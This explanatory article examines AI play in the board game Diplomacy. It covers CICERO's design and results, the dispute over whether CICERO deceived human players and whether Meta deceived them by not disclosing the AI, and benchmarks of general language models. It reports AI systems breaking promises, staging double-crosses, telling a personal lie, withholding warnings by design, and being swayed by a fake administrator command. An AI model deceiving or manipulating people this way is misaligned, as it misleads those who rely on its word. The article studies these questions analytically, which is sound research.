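# The game Diplomacy as a test of negotiation, cooperation and deception in AI

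## The rules of Diplomacy and how CICERO plays

Diplomacy is a strategy board game for seven players, set in Europe before the First World War. Allan B. Calhamer created it in 1954, and it went on sale in 1959. There are no dice, and players make deals in private before revealing their moves simultaneously. The deals are not binding. AI researchers have used the game for several decades to study how programs cooperate with rivals. The best-known program to play it is CICERO, which Meta presented in 2022. Other researchers have since argued over how honest CICERO was, and separate projects, including DeepMind's negotiation agents and a variant called Welfare Diplomacy, have tried to make cooperation more rewarding.

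### The rules

Each player runs one of seven powers: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. The map has 75 land and sea provinces, 34 of which are supply centers. Each center supports one army or fleet. A year has a spring turn and a fall turn, and centers change hands only after the fall turn.

On each turn, the players first negotiate, mostly in pairs and in private. Then they write secret orders for all their units and reveal them at the same time. A unit can hold its place, move to a neighbouring province, or support another unit, and a fleet can also carry an army across water. Every unit has a strength of one, and equal forces block each other, so a lone attacker cannot push out a lone defender. A supporting unit stays where it is and adds one to the strength of another unit's move or defence. Players can support each other's units, and much of the negotiation is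 about this support.

Suppose that in a fall turn a German army sits alone in Belgium, a supply center. France has a fleet in the North Sea and England has one in the English Channel, and both seas border Belgium. If France attacks with England's support, it wins two against one and takes the center, perhaps in exchange for helping England next year. But the Channel also borders Brest, a French home center, and the North Sea borders London, an English one, and both are empty. England could promise support and sail into Brest instead. The attack on Belgium would then fail, and France would lose Brest. Or France could sail into London while the English fleet wastes its turn supporting an attack that France doesn't make.

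The rules do not punish betrayal. Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), the sixth edition of the rulebook, lets players say anything they like and makes even written agreements non-binding. The publisher's two-page summary, *Quick Start Rules*, warns that consistent liars eventually run out of allies.

A player who holds 18 centers wins outright. Otherwise the survivors can agree to a draw, or the game stops at a turn or time limit and the player with the most centers wins. Online leagues often divide the points among players instead. Under sum-of-squares scoring, which applied in CICERO's games, each player's share is proportional to the square of the number of centers they hold, so ten centers earn four times as many points as five.

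The full game, in which players can talk freely in private, is called full-press Diplomacy. In no-press Diplomacy, players can communicate only through their moves. Both versions are zero-sum among the seven players, whose shares always add up to 100%, so one player's gain is always a loss to others. (In a general-sum game, all players can gain together.) Any two players can still cooperate to gain at the expense of the other five.

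### Why the methods for chess and poker fall short

Many of the strongest programs for chess, Go and poker learned by self-play, which means they played against copies of themselves and shifted towards whatever worked. In a two-player zero-sum game, suitable algorithms with enough computing power are mathematically guaranteed to converge on a strategy that, if the game is balanced, does not lose on average to any opponent. This holds whether or not the opponent plays like a human.

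Whom a program trains with matters a great deal in a game where several players need each other. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives language as the clearest example. A program that learned to communicate only with copies of itself would almost certainly not arrive at English, and would make a poor partner for an English speaker.

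The problem also arises when players don't talk. A support order counts only if it matches the supported move exactly, so two allies must coordinate on who attacks and who supports. Either arrangement works as long as both expect it. A program trained with copies of itself will settle on a set of habits that may differ from those of human players.

Meta's earlier no-press agent, DORA, had this problem. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues trained it without any human games (*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, 2021). In a two-player version of the game, France against Austria, DORA beat top human players with an average score of 78% after a correction for luck. In the seven-player game, where an equal share is 14.3%, one DORA scored about 11% among six copies of SearchBot, a program that relies on human data. One SearchBot among six DORAs did far worse, at 1.1%. DORAs from two separate training runs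 also did poorly against each other, each scoring between 3% and 8% when surrounded by copies of the other. Weak play cannot explain all of this, because DORA is strong when it plays among copies of itself. Each training run seems to produce its own conventions.

The result against human players was similar but milder. In a 200-game no-press tournament with 62 human participants, DORA averaged 13%, roughly an even share, and ranked 32nd of the 43 players who completed at least five games. It was mediocre among humans, far from its dominance in the two-player game.

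Poker methods are still useful in Diplomacy. Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, combined a search technique from poker programs with a model trained on human games, and their agent ranked in the top 2% of players on a popular Diplomacy website. Self-play without human data falls short. Starting from human play and then using unrestricted self-play does not fully solve the problem, because the program drifts away from human habits as training goes on. The winner of the 200-game tournament, Meta's Diplodocus, kept self-play but was penalized for straying from the way humans move. Its two versions had average scores of 27% and 26% and came first and third in the ratings. CICERO adopted this approach and added conversation.

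### How CICERO turns a plan into a message

CICERO combines a planner, which works out moves, with a language model, which writes messages. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, *Science*, 2022) describes the design. Most of the detail about how it works is in a companion document, *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022).

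The language model has 2.7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and had already been trained on internet text. Meta trained it further on 40,408 human games with dialogue from webDiplomacy.net, which contain about 12.9 million messages. It learned to predict the next message from one player to another, given the conversations so far, the board, the recent moves and the sender's skill rating. During play, CICERO always set that rating to the highest of five levels so that the model would imitate better players.

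A program trained only to imitate Diplomacy players sounds like one, but its messages aren't based on a plan. Meta therefore gave the model another input, called the intent, which is a set of planned moves for the sender and the recipient. Changing the intent changes the message, even when the board is the same. For example, if the intent has CICERO moving into Bulgaria with its partner's support, the model might write a message requesting that support.

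The records of human games did not include the players' intents, so Meta had to infer them. It trained a separate model to read a conversation and predict the moves it pointed to, then used the model to label every message. The moves that the two players went on to make would have been misleading labels whenever the sender was lying or later messages changed the plan. To deal with later changes of plan, the labelling model read the conversation only up to the message in question, followed by two invented messages in which both sides confirmed their orders.

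Lies could also make the labels inaccurate, so Meta trained the labelling model on "truthful" data. It gave each player's turn a lie score, which estimated how likely someone was to open the next turn with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn". It then removed the 5% of turns with the highest scores from the labelling model's training data. On a test set of 194 messages, this step increased the share of predictions containing the moves that the message mentioned, from 93% to 97%. Meta never rewarded CICERO for honesty, and the language model still learned from the whole collection, including the lies, with each message labelled by the moves its words implied.

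The labels made the model's messages match the plans more often. Two expert players, both members of the research team, rated messages for 126 game situations without knowing which version of the model had written them. They judged 93% of messages consistent with the plan when the model received an intent, compared with 83% when it received only the board and the conversation.

### How CICERO chooses its moves

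Before CICERO can plan, it has to predict what the other players will do. Its first prediction comes from a model that imitates human moves based on the board and the conversation, and this model is easy to fool. In one test position, it gave a 94% probability that England would convoy an army to Norway. Russia then sent England a message thanking it for agreeing to convoy to Belgium. England had not agreed to this, but the model now gave an 85% probability to the convoy to Belgium. In human games, such thanks usually follow a real agreement, and the model had learned this correlation without learning that the agreement is what causes the move.

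CICERO corrects for this with a planning algorithm called piKL, which uses the human-like guess as an anchor. It assumes that each player wants a high expected score but also stays fairly close to what a human would do in that position after that conversation. Formally, each player i maximises

U = u(π) − λ · D(π ‖ τ)

Here π is the player's policy, meaning the probability it gives to each possible action, and u(π) is the expected score of that policy given what the others do. The anchor policy τ is the prediction of human play. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another, and λ sets the price of departing. The solution has a simple form:

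π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(Q(a) / λ)

The probability of an action is proportional to its anchor probability multiplied by exp(Q(a)/λ), where Q(a) is the action's value. Since each player's values depend on what the others do, piKL works in rounds. In each round, it computes a policy for each player against the current predictions for the rest, then averages the result into those predictions. The larger λ is, the closer the predictions stay to how humans usually play and the less the values affect them.

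An example with invented numbers shows how strongly λ affects a player's choice. Suppose a player has promised support, and the anchor policy assigns a probability of 0.9 to keeping the promise and 0.1 to betrayal. Measured as a share of the total score, keeping the promise has a value of 0.50 and betrayal 0.55. With λ = 0.1, the two weights are 0.9 × e⁵ and 0.1 × e⁵·⁵, and the player keeps the promise about 85% of the time. With λ = 0.01, they are 0.9 × e⁵⁰ and 0.1 × e⁵⁵, and the player betrays about 94% of the time.

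People differ in how closely they follow habit or their own words, so CICERO drew λ for other players from six values, which ranged from 0.001 to 0.3 before some adjustment for the position. It predicted each opponent's moves separately, using only its own conversation with that opponent, so that its prediction for France, for example, would not depend on a secret deal between Italy and Austria. A further step restored the likely correlations between the other players' moves, since they too had been making deals that CICERO could not see.

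For its own move CICERO used a different rule. It picked the single action with the highest

value + λ × log(anchor probability), with λ = 0.003

In the invented example, keeping the promise comes to about 0.4997 and betrayal to about 0.5431, so CICERO would betray. The anchor's nine-to-one preference for keeping the promise adds only 0.003 × log 9, or about 0.007, so CICERO would choose any betrayal expected to add more than that to its share of the score. Brown and colleagues accurately write that the agent preferred consistency with its dialogue if several actions had similar predicted values.

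CICERO's value estimates come from self-play with a penalty for departing from human play. Meta ran that training without dialogue because simulating conversations would have taken too much computation. The estimates therefore depend on the board and recent moves but not on what anyone has said, so breaking a promise does not in itself lower them.

The planner responds sensibly to what people say. In one demonstration, CICERO, playing France, proposes to England that they stop fighting. If England agrees, CICERO predicts with 85% probability that England will withdraw, and pulls back its own fleet. If England says it cannot trust France, CICERO expects an attack, keeps its armies on the coast to defend and sends its fleet to attack Edinburgh. If England demands that France also leave Kiel and Holland, CICERO withdraws the fleet but keeps its armies in place, since vacating those centers would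 expose it too much.

### Intents during play, and the message filters

The planner supplies the intent for each message. An intent pairs the move CICERO currently plans to make with a move for the recipient. CICERO chooses the recipient's move by picking the one that is best for itself from those the recipient might plausibly make, so its requests for help are usually ones the other player could have reasons to accept.

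CICERO recomputes its intents whenever it sends or receives a message, and at the end of the turn it plays the latest plan. A message can therefore match CICERO's plan when it is sent but not the move that follows. In the fast league games, though, CICERO reused an intent for several outgoing messages if nothing new had come in. A separate machine also handled the conversation with each opponent, so a message could be slightly out of date with the other conversations. Bakhtin and colleagues call the resulting dialogue "largely honest and helpful", but critics have disputed this.

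Each message must pass several filters before CICERO sends it. The first is a set of 16 classifiers that screen for nonsense, such as references to impossible moves or contradictions of earlier messages. These classifiers caught 83% of nonsense messages in an earlier test, and in the league games they rejected 53% of the messages the language model produced.

A second filter checks the message against the intent. It estimates how likely CICERO's planned move would seem to a reader of the conversation before and after the message, and blocks the message if that likelihood drops by enough. In testing, the filter caught 65% of the messages that contradicted their intent, but it also blocked 24% of the others. The 65% figure is rough because it is based on only 20 contradictory messages.

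The last main filter is meant to remove messages that would hurt CICERO's strategy, such as an honest message that warns a player of an attack. For each of eight candidate messages, CICERO predicts how the recipient would move after reading it and how well CICERO's own planned move would then do. If the candidates differ enough in expected value, it discards the worst three and picks at random from the rest. In 62% of cases, expert players preferred the messages that passed this filter to the ones it removed. The filter does not make CICERO say false things, but it does make CICERO less likely to tell players what they would most like to know.

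### The league results

Meta entered CICERO in an online league on webDiplomacy.net between 19 August and 13 October 2022. It played 40 anonymous games against 82 human opponents, with five minutes for each negotiation turn and a fixed end after the game year 1908. The website tells its users that it takes part in AI research, but the opponents did not know they were playing against a program until the study was over. None of them voiced a suspicion during a game, though one did in a chat afterwards.

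CICERO's mean score was 25.8%, against 12.4% for its opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. The seven players' scores in each game add up to 100%, so a high score for CICERO lowers its opponents' average. An equal share would be 14.3%, and CICERO scored about 1.8 times that. This is strong human play but not superhuman. Among the 19 participants who played at least five games, CICERO came second to a person who averaged 35% over 11 games.

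Conversation appears to have helped CICERO coordinate with other players. The supplement compares the orders CICERO played with those it would have given at the start of each turn, before anyone had spoken. The number of successful supported moves between CICERO and another player rose from about 2.1 to 2.6 per game. Human players in the same games managed 3.5, so CICERO still coordinated less than they did.

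The intents' contribution to winning is harder to determine. In simulated games against six programs that imitate humans, CICERO scored 32.0%, and a version without intents or filters scored 35.5%. Brown and colleagues attribute this to the opponents, which respond to the number of friendly messages and hardly at all to their content, and more messages get through without the filters. People are presumably harder to win over just by sending more messages, but the team did not run the same comparison against humans.

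CICERO still sent some messages that contradicted its plans or misread the board. It considered only how a message would affect the current turn's moves, not how it might affect a relationship over the rest of the game. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that time pressure helped keep these mistakes from revealing that CICERO was an AI, and they suggest games with longer negotiations as a harder test.

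## Was CICERO deceptive?

Meta's claim that CICERO was "largely honest" rests mainly on the fact that its language model based messages to other players on the moves its planner had chosen at the time. Critics who read the game transcripts found broken promises and what looked like a planned double-cross. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as deception.

### Meta's case

CICERO gave its real plan to the language model that wrote its messages. It did not search for the false plan most likely to fool its opponents and give the model that instead, as a program built to lie could. Bakhtin and colleagues write that using the real plan "maximizes Cicero's honesty and its ability to coordinate". They accepted the risk that an honest message could reveal to a player which of their territories CICERO was about to attack.

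Some messages contradicted the plan anyway, but these look more like mistakes than tactics. In the supplement to their paper, Bakhtin and colleagues report that a Diplomacy expert reviewed five games CICERO played against itself, to see what the intent filter was blocking. The expert found no blocked contradiction that would have helped CICERO. If the program had learned to lie to gain an advantage, some of the blocked contradictions probably would have helped it.

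Members of the team made stronger statements in public. Mike Lewis wrote on Twitter in 2022 that CICERO was designed to "never intentionally backstab" and that "all its messages correspond to actions it currently plans to take". That December the team took questions on Reddit under the name MetaAI_Official. Noam Brown wrote that CICERO always gave its language model the action it intended, but "might strategically withhold details of its plans" from a player it was going to attack. Jonathan Gray added that the filter for contradictory messages removed only "the most egregious cases". Alexander Miller said CICERO sometimes changed its mind but did not lie to mislead. Andrew Goff, an expert player on the team, made the strongest claim, writing that CICERO only "lied" by accident. He said it meant its messages when it sent them and then changed its plan.

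The qualifiers did not always survive in the press, as the headline of Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie* shows.

### The critics' case

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, reached the opposite conclusion and called CICERO "an expert liar". Their survey, published in the journal *Patterns* in 2024, defines deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than telling the truth. They consider a commitment honest only if the player means it when making it and then keeps it, and they argue that CICERO failed on both counts.

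In Park and colleagues' main example, CICERO played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, CICERO told Germany that they were ready to attack. The researchers call this premeditated deception because CICERO planned the attack before making its arrangement with England. CICERO won the game with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. The researchers say that repeated deception helped it win, though one game can't show how much.

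They also describe two betrayals. In the same game, CICERO agreed with England to create a demilitarized zone, an area both players keep their units out of, and soon after proposed to Germany that they attack England. In another game CICERO, as Austria, attacked the person playing Russia despite their non-aggression agreement. When Russia asked why, CICERO replied that it had expected Russia to take guaranteed gains in Turkey and then betray Austria.

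In the last example, CICERO's infrastructure failed for ten minutes during a game, and a player later asked where it had been. CICERO answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues call this a bald-faced lie, and suggest that it may have made the other player trust CICERO more.

Meta replied briefly to the criticism, telling the *New York Post* that its researchers' models were "trained solely to play the game Diplomacy". This bears on how far the findings apply outside the game, but it does not answer any of the examples. The team's 2022 explanation, that CICERO meant its promises and later changed its plans, is a much better defence. Park and colleagues address it only for the North Sea case. They quote Lewis's words about never intentionally backstabbing, but the other half of his tweet, which limits the claim to what CICERO "currently plans", appears only in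 their reference list.

*We need to talk about Cicero*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes Meta's original article for flagging none of these deceptions. This is a little unfair, because Bakhtin and colleagues admitted that CICERO occasionally contradicted its plans, but they didn't report how many promises it broke.

### What counts as deception

*A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* sets out the usual understanding that deceiving someone means causing a false belief on purpose. Misleading someone by accident is therefore not deception. If the test is what the speaker intended when speaking, a sincere promise remains sincere even if the speaker breaks it an hour later.

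Park and colleagues drop the requirement of intention because it is hard to say whether an AI system has beliefs or aims. They care about risk, and someone who relies on a false assurance suffers the same loss whether or not the system intended to deceive. *AI Deception* (2025), a later survey with the same main title as their paper, also drops the requirement. It bases its definition on studies of deception in animals, where researchers can rarely ask about intentions either.

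Their definition still excludes plain accidents, because the false beliefs have to form a pattern that serves some other outcome, such as winning. They also suggest a simpler test, which is whether we would call the behaviour deceptive in a human. But this brings back the question of intention, because most of us would want to know whether a human who broke a promise ever meant to keep it.

So CICERO can count as deceptive in a game under one definition but not under the other. How often this happens depends on how CICERO came to mislead people, and its design made several ways possible.

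### Testing the cases against the design

Goff described cases in which CICERO makes a sincere promise and later drops it, and the attack on Russia may well be an example. If so, CICERO planned to leave Russia alone and said so, then received more messages, changed its plan and attacked. It would not have lied when it made the agreement, and the promise would not be deceptive under a definition based on intention at the moment of speaking.

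CICERO probably meets Park and colleagues' definition of deception. It predicted each opponent's moves partly from their conversation, then looked for its best reply. If Russia believed an agreement with CICERO and moved its armies elsewhere, CICERO would tend to predict that, and the undefended border would make an attack more attractive. CICERO's promises could therefore give it a reason to break them. When choosing moves, it also gave very little weight to what it had said. The critics offer only a handful of selected examples, which cannot show a pattern across 40 games, but CICERO's design gives good reason to expect one.

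CICERO's explanation to Russia is weak evidence for either side. The intents contained moves but no reasons, which Bakhtin and colleagues concede limited CICERO's ability to explain its actions. The language model produced an explanation that a human player might give after a stab, which may or may not match what the planner had calculated.

In games with people, about 2% of the messages that an early version of CICERO produced contradicted the plan behind them, and the filter missed roughly a third of these in testing. If the league games were similar, about one contradictory message per game would have reached an opponent. The real number could be higher, because 7% of unfiltered messages did not fit the plan in situations that experts chose as interesting.

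A stray error of this kind meets neither definition, since nobody intended it and it serves no purpose. However, the value filter may have made the surviving errors less random. Suppose CICERO plans to attack England, and the language model writes several honest messages and one mistaken reassurance. The honest messages would warn England, so they score badly and the filter is most likely to remove them, while the reassurance scores well. The expert's review of five games does not rule this out, because the expert examined only contradictions that the intent filter had stopped.

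Meta deliberately built CICERO to keep quiet about its planned attacks. In the supplement, Bakhtin and colleagues compare this to Rock-Paper-Scissors, where no sensible player announces Rock. They set the value filter to step in about 15% of the time. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* cites CICERO as a system in which hiding information emerged without an explicit model of the opponent. That seems wrong, since the filter works by predicting how the recipient will move after reading each message.

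Keeping quiet about an attack is not a lie, but it can be deception in the ordinary sense, which can include deliberately keeping someone ignorant or helping a false belief persist. A definition that looks only at what a speaker asserts would exclude it. The difference between these definitions matters most after CICERO has dropped a promise. The other player still believes the promise, CICERO's new plan depends on that belief, and the filter tends to remove any message that would correct it. Park and colleagues' definition covers this if it happens regularly.

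CICERO asked other players for whichever plausible move suited it best. A move counted as plausible if it was at least a tenth as likely as the most likely one, both in the planner's prediction and in a model of what people propose. This alone is not deceptive, because a request is not a statement of fact and everyone in Diplomacy asks for things that help them.

When CICERO planned an attack, it rated the other player's possible moves on the assumption that the attack would go ahead. If the plan was to take London, the best move to suggest to England could be one that left London empty. CICERO could suggest that move without mentioning the attack or writing anything false. Most people would say that a human who did this had tricked England, and the behavior fits Park and colleagues' definition if it happens often. It is harder to say whether CICERO intended to mislead. No part of it had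 the goal of making England believe something false, but two parts chose messages or proposals by how well England's response would serve CICERO's plan, so Goff's "by accident" is too generous.

The critics' best example, the North Sea case, could belong to more than one of these groups. They argue that CICERO cannot simply have changed its plan, since it had planned the attack before it reassured England. The order of the messages makes a change of plan less likely, but CICERO replanned after every message, so it could have dropped the attack and then returned to it. Or the reassurance may have been an error that the filter missed.

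It is also possible that the reassurance contradicted no plan. CICERO promised to defend England *if* someone invaded, and an intent is a list of orders that cannot include conditions. The planner also chose moves only for the current turn, and a model that imitates human players filled in the later ones to save time, so a promise about next year did not rest on any plan that CICERO was going to follow. Lewis's statement that all of CICERO's messages matched its current plans is true, at best, for the current turn.

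A less innocent possibility is that CICERO's language model learned from its training data to write reassurances when the plan was to attack. Meta labelled the training messages with the sender's planned moves, as predicted by a model that read all of that player's conversations up to that point, including those with third parties. If a human had plotted with Germany and then reassured England, this model could have predicted the attack, and the friendly message would have entered the training data labelled with a hostile plan. It is not known how often this happened. Bakhtin and colleagues note that people rarely state hostile plans honestly, so the language model would have had few honest examples to copy.

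CICERO's planner played no part in its message about a girlfriend. Bakhtin and colleagues found that the language model tended to invent details about its personal life, because players in the training games often chatted about theirs. They blocked about 100 words and phrases to reduce the problem. Imitation of those players is enough to explain the message, though Park and colleagues explain it as part of an effort to win by building trust. The message did support the other player's belief that CICERO was human, and Meta had its own reasons for wanting players to believe that.

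### The records that would settle the facts

CICERO's intent when it sent a particular promise, its later intents and its final orders would together show whether the promise was sincere and whether CICERO kept it. Its promise to England was false from the start if CICERO already planned to attack, but sincere and later broken if it formed the plan only afterwards.

Comparing CICERO's messages with its final moves is not enough to show whether it was deceptive, because a lie and a sincere promise that it later dropped can look identical. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) makes this comparison for players in a later set of games. CICERO was less deceptive than the humans in those games, according to USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024).

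Some of the material is public. Park told Courthouse News that the critics worked from data Meta had submitted with its paper, including the transcripts where they found the North Sea messages. Meta has also released CICERO's code and models. It did not publish the human messages it used for training, though Meta's *CICERO AI negotiates, persuades, and cooperates with people* invites researchers to apply for access to data. Those messages would help show whether the language model had learned to pair friendly words with hostile plans. It is unclear whether the intents behind each league message are available anywhere. Without them, researchers could run the released models on the published positions to see what CICERO tends to plan there, but this would not recover its plan at the time.

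### Not telling players about the AI

CICERO's opponents did not know that one of the players was a program, and there is little doubt that this was intentional. In the supplement, Bakhtin and colleagues explain that they wanted a blind test of whether CICERO could pass as a human. They also expected that players who knew about an AI would try to identify it and then favour it or gang up on it, which would spoil the comparison with humans. This fear had some basis in Meta's earlier no-press experiments, where several players said they had tried to find the agent specifically to attack it, though they often could not tell which player it was.

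After the study, Meta told all the participants about CICERO, asked for consent to publish their conversations with it, and gave them a way to contact the researchers. The team decided against having a person chat on CICERO's behalf after games. Goff said in the Reddit session that every such solution "felt like we'd be faking it".

The objection is that consent came too late. By the time players could refuse to have their messages published, they had already spent two hours negotiating with a machine. The website's general notice about AI research did not specify which games included an AI. Park and colleagues want laws requiring AI systems to be clearly distinguishable from people, and Bakhtin and colleagues themselves mention mandatory disclosure in commercial and political settings as a protection against manipulation.

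The stakes in an anonymous board game are low, and a blind test is hard to run if everyone knows about it. These are reasonable grounds for not telling players about CICERO, but they justify a deception rather than show that none occurred. Meta wanted players to believe CICERO was human, at least until the study ended, so Meta deceived them even under the stricter definition.

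## Does winning at Diplomacy depend on lying?

Diplomacy is widely known for ending friendships. Carter (2026), in *Six Hours as a Weekend Dictator*, blames this mainly on the double-dealing, but adds that competitive players believe the best of them can win without lying.

One view is that winning depends on lying. Only one player can reach 18 centers, so an ally who wants to win outright has to turn on the others at some point, and lying about when lets that player strike first. If this decides games, stronger programs should lie more often. The other view is that good tactics and dependable partners decide games, and that a known liar soon runs out of partners. Some top players deceive others on purpose without ever writing anything untrue, so betrayal doesn't require lying.

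### CICERO against players who knew about it

The main later test of CICERO is *More Victories, Less Cooperation*. Wichayaporn Wongkamjan of the University of Maryland and colleagues ran 24 games, with over 200 hours of human play. Two to four people from Diplomacy forums played in each game, and copies of CICERO played the other powers. Unlike the people who faced CICERO in Meta's games, they knew from the start that they were playing against a program. They labelled each message they sent as true, a lie or neutral, and noted which messages they received seemed to be lies.

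To compare words with moves, the team needed software that could list the moves promised in a message. They trained a parser on 8,878 passages from earlier human games, labelled in Abstract Meaning Representation (a notation that records who does what in a sentence). If a player agrees to move to Sweden but attacks Norway instead, the software counts a broken commitment, even if the player simply changed plans. To measure persuasion, the team had the humans enter their planned moves at the start of each turn, before anyone spoke, and logged CICERO's intents. The team counted a player as persuaded if they dropped the original plan and made a move that someone else had suggested.

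A copy of CICERO won 20 of the 24 games. The team says this strongly suggests superhuman strategy. That seems too generous, because CICERO held 99 of the 168 seats and its copies would have won about 14 games if every seat had had an equal chance. Still, CICERO's average final center count was higher than the humans' for all seven powers. The gap was small for Italy (4.1 against 3.9) and large for Austria (7.9 against 1.0).

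CICERO broke fewer commitments per message than the humans did. The software flagged 0.76% of CICERO's messages to humans, compared with 1.5% of the messages that humans sent each other and 1.2% of those they sent to CICERO. But CICERO wrote about twice as many messages as a human player, so the number of flagged messages per player was nearly the same, at about 1.3 a game for each copy of CICERO and 1.4 for each human.

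These counts are rough. When experts checked a sample, only about half of the messages the software flagged were real broken commitments, and it had missed about three in ten of the real ones. The software also cannot detect a false offer of alliance that doesn't mention a specific move, and humans often lie about alliances.

The humans labelled 318 of their own messages as lies. They sent 273 of these to CICERO, about 5% of their messages to it, and 45 to each other, about 2% of their messages to other people. The published rates, 3.7% and 0.6%, exaggerate the gap because both are shares of all the messages humans sent. The humans were poor judges of honesty. They suspected 14.4% of CICERO's messages of being lies, twice the rate for messages from other people, and caught only five of the 45 lies they told each other.

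CICERO was clearly worse than humans at persuasion. Both tried to change another player's moves in about 8% of their messages, but humans succeeded with other humans 21.1% of the time, compared with 10.9% for CICERO. Distrust may explain some of this gap, since the players knew a program was in the game and became good at spotting it.

### How much CICERO gained from talking

Wongkamjan's team also ran 180 games in which CICERO played all seven powers. In each game, three copies could send messages and four were silent. Depending on the game, the three talkers had CICERO's full language ability, could send only messages about moves, or sent random messages from old human games. Messages about moves did best, but they added only 0.2 centers compared with random messages, which was not a statistically significant difference. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centers.

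The test does not rule out a useful effect, because the 95% interval for the benefit of talking about moves runs from −0.5 to 0.9 centers, and a gain of 0.9 would be large in a game where the average player has fewer than five. Copies of CICERO may also respond to talk differently from people. But Meta's no-press agent Diplodocus, which could not talk, scored about as well against humans as CICERO did in its league. The opponents and formats differed, so the comparison is loose.

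CICERO's success therefore seems to have come mostly from its choice of moves. This is evidence that a program doesn't have to be an unusually good liar to win. It is weaker evidence that reliable alliances are valuable, because CICERO was not especially good at getting people to work with it either.

### How general-purpose language models play

Meta built CICERO specifically for Diplomacy, but *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025; presented at AAAI 2026) introduces software that lets ordinary language models play full-press Diplomacy without any training on the game.

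The software turns the board into text. For each unit, it lists the neighboring provinces, the nearest enemy units, the nearest centers the player does not own, and the possible moves. The model also receives its current goals, the recent orders, a rating of every other player on a scale from enemy to ally, and a private diary of its earlier plans.

Each turn starts with up to three rounds of messages. Before writing its orders, the model writes a private summary of the talks, which the prompt says should include the moves it has agreed to and "whether you intend to fulfil them". This summary is close to the record that the public debate about CICERO lacks. A model may leave things out of its summary, but it has no obvious reason to lie there because the other players never see it.

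In the main benchmark, each tested model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small model from Mistral. The games ran to 1925 at the latest. A model's score is the number of years it survived plus its final number of centers, with a bonus for winning early. OpenAI's o3 averaged 41.2, Moonshot's Kimi-K2 40.6, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash 39.5. Mistral-Small scored 31.1, and Gemma 3 12B came last with 29.4. The leaders' margins of error are around three points, so they are effectively tied. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have since overtaken them.

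Basic competence probably explains much of the difference in the models' results. Between 6% and 14% of the models' orders were invalid, and the weaker models often left their units where they were. After Duffy and colleagues rewrote the instructions to urge constant attack, Devstral-Small won nine of ten games as France, up from three of ten.

Full games take a lot of computing and their results vary a lot, so the researchers also used a method called Critical State Analysis. They saved one position, replayed a single turn from it 30 to 120 times, and changed one thing, such as the prompt. This takes about an eightieth of the computing needed for the same number of full games.

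They used this method to test whether lying is persuasive. In the saved position, all the other powers regarded Turkey as an enemy, and the model playing Turkey had one round of talks to improve relations. The researchers told it which approach to take and ran 20 trials of each. Lying worked much more often than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy, but so did a sincere apology. A fake administrator's command to obey Turkey changed the other players' attitudes most. Those players were all copies of Mistral-Small, and the experiment measured only how they rated Turkey afterwards. The results show that lies can win over a weak model for a turn, but a player trying to win the game also has to deal with the consequences of lying in later turns.

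### Do the stronger models lie more?

Duffy and colleagues also tracked how often four models kept their promises as France, in eight games each. They had one copy of GPT-4o find the promises in the messages and another decide whether the next set of orders kept them. Overall, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke the fewest, at 35.2%, and Kimi-K2 the most, at 51.2%. The rates depended heavily on the kind of promise:

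| Share of promises broken | Defence | Neutrality | Joint attack | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19% | 10% | 60% | 66% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49% | 30% | 62% | 72% |
| Qwen3 | 34% | 25% | 62% | 74% |
| Mistral-Small | 29% | 23% | 78% | 76% |

These numbers are much higher than the rates of about 1% in the CICERO study, but they aren't directly comparable because that study divided by all messages and this one divides by promises. The judge also counted phrases like "we should" as implicit promises. It compared promises with orders and did not use the models' private summaries, so the table shows broken promises but not how many of them were lies.

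Many of the broken support promises are probably mistakes, because the prompt lists the supports a model can give to its own units, but the model has to work out the exact orders for supporting other players. Duffy and colleagues suggest instead that models break the promises that would most limit their freedom. That may be part of the explanation, but to show it, they would need to separate failed attempts from deliberate refusals.

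Promises of defence and neutrality are a better test, because a model can often keep them by leaving another player alone. Kimi-K2 broke 49% of its defence promises, which include non-aggression pacts, and Gemini broke 19%, yet their benchmark scores were almost the same. Gemini seems to have lost little or nothing by keeping more of these promises, at least against weak opponents that may not have been good at punishing betrayal.

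The best-known evidence for the opposite view comes from games that Duffy ran for the newsletter Every in 2025. According to the subtitle of Every's *We Made Top AI Models Compete in a Game of Diplomacy* (2025), the models that did best learned to lie and betray. The makers' launch note on Product Hunt describes tests of 18 models, in which o3 won by lying and betraying other players, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused to betray anyone, even when losing. Xataka On reported that o3 kept up false alliances for more than 40 turns.

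These accounts are useful illustrations, but they include no count of lies or comparison of how often honest and dishonest models won. The games were broadcast on Twitch as a public show as well as an experiment, and the most dramatic episodes were the most likely to be retold. Two models also differ in far more than their honesty, so a difference in their results may have other causes.

Some evidence suggests that o3's moves mattered more than its messages. When Duffy and colleagues repeated their benchmark without communication, o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points. With communication, its lead was only 0.65 points, which could easily be chance. If o3 owed its success mainly to manipulation, its lead should have been larger when it could talk. The researchers suggest that o3's good relations with other players made it reluctant to take their territory, but they did not test this explanation separately.

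The most direct test would be to have one strong model play many games with lying allowed and many with lying forbidden, but none of these studies did this.

### What successful human players say

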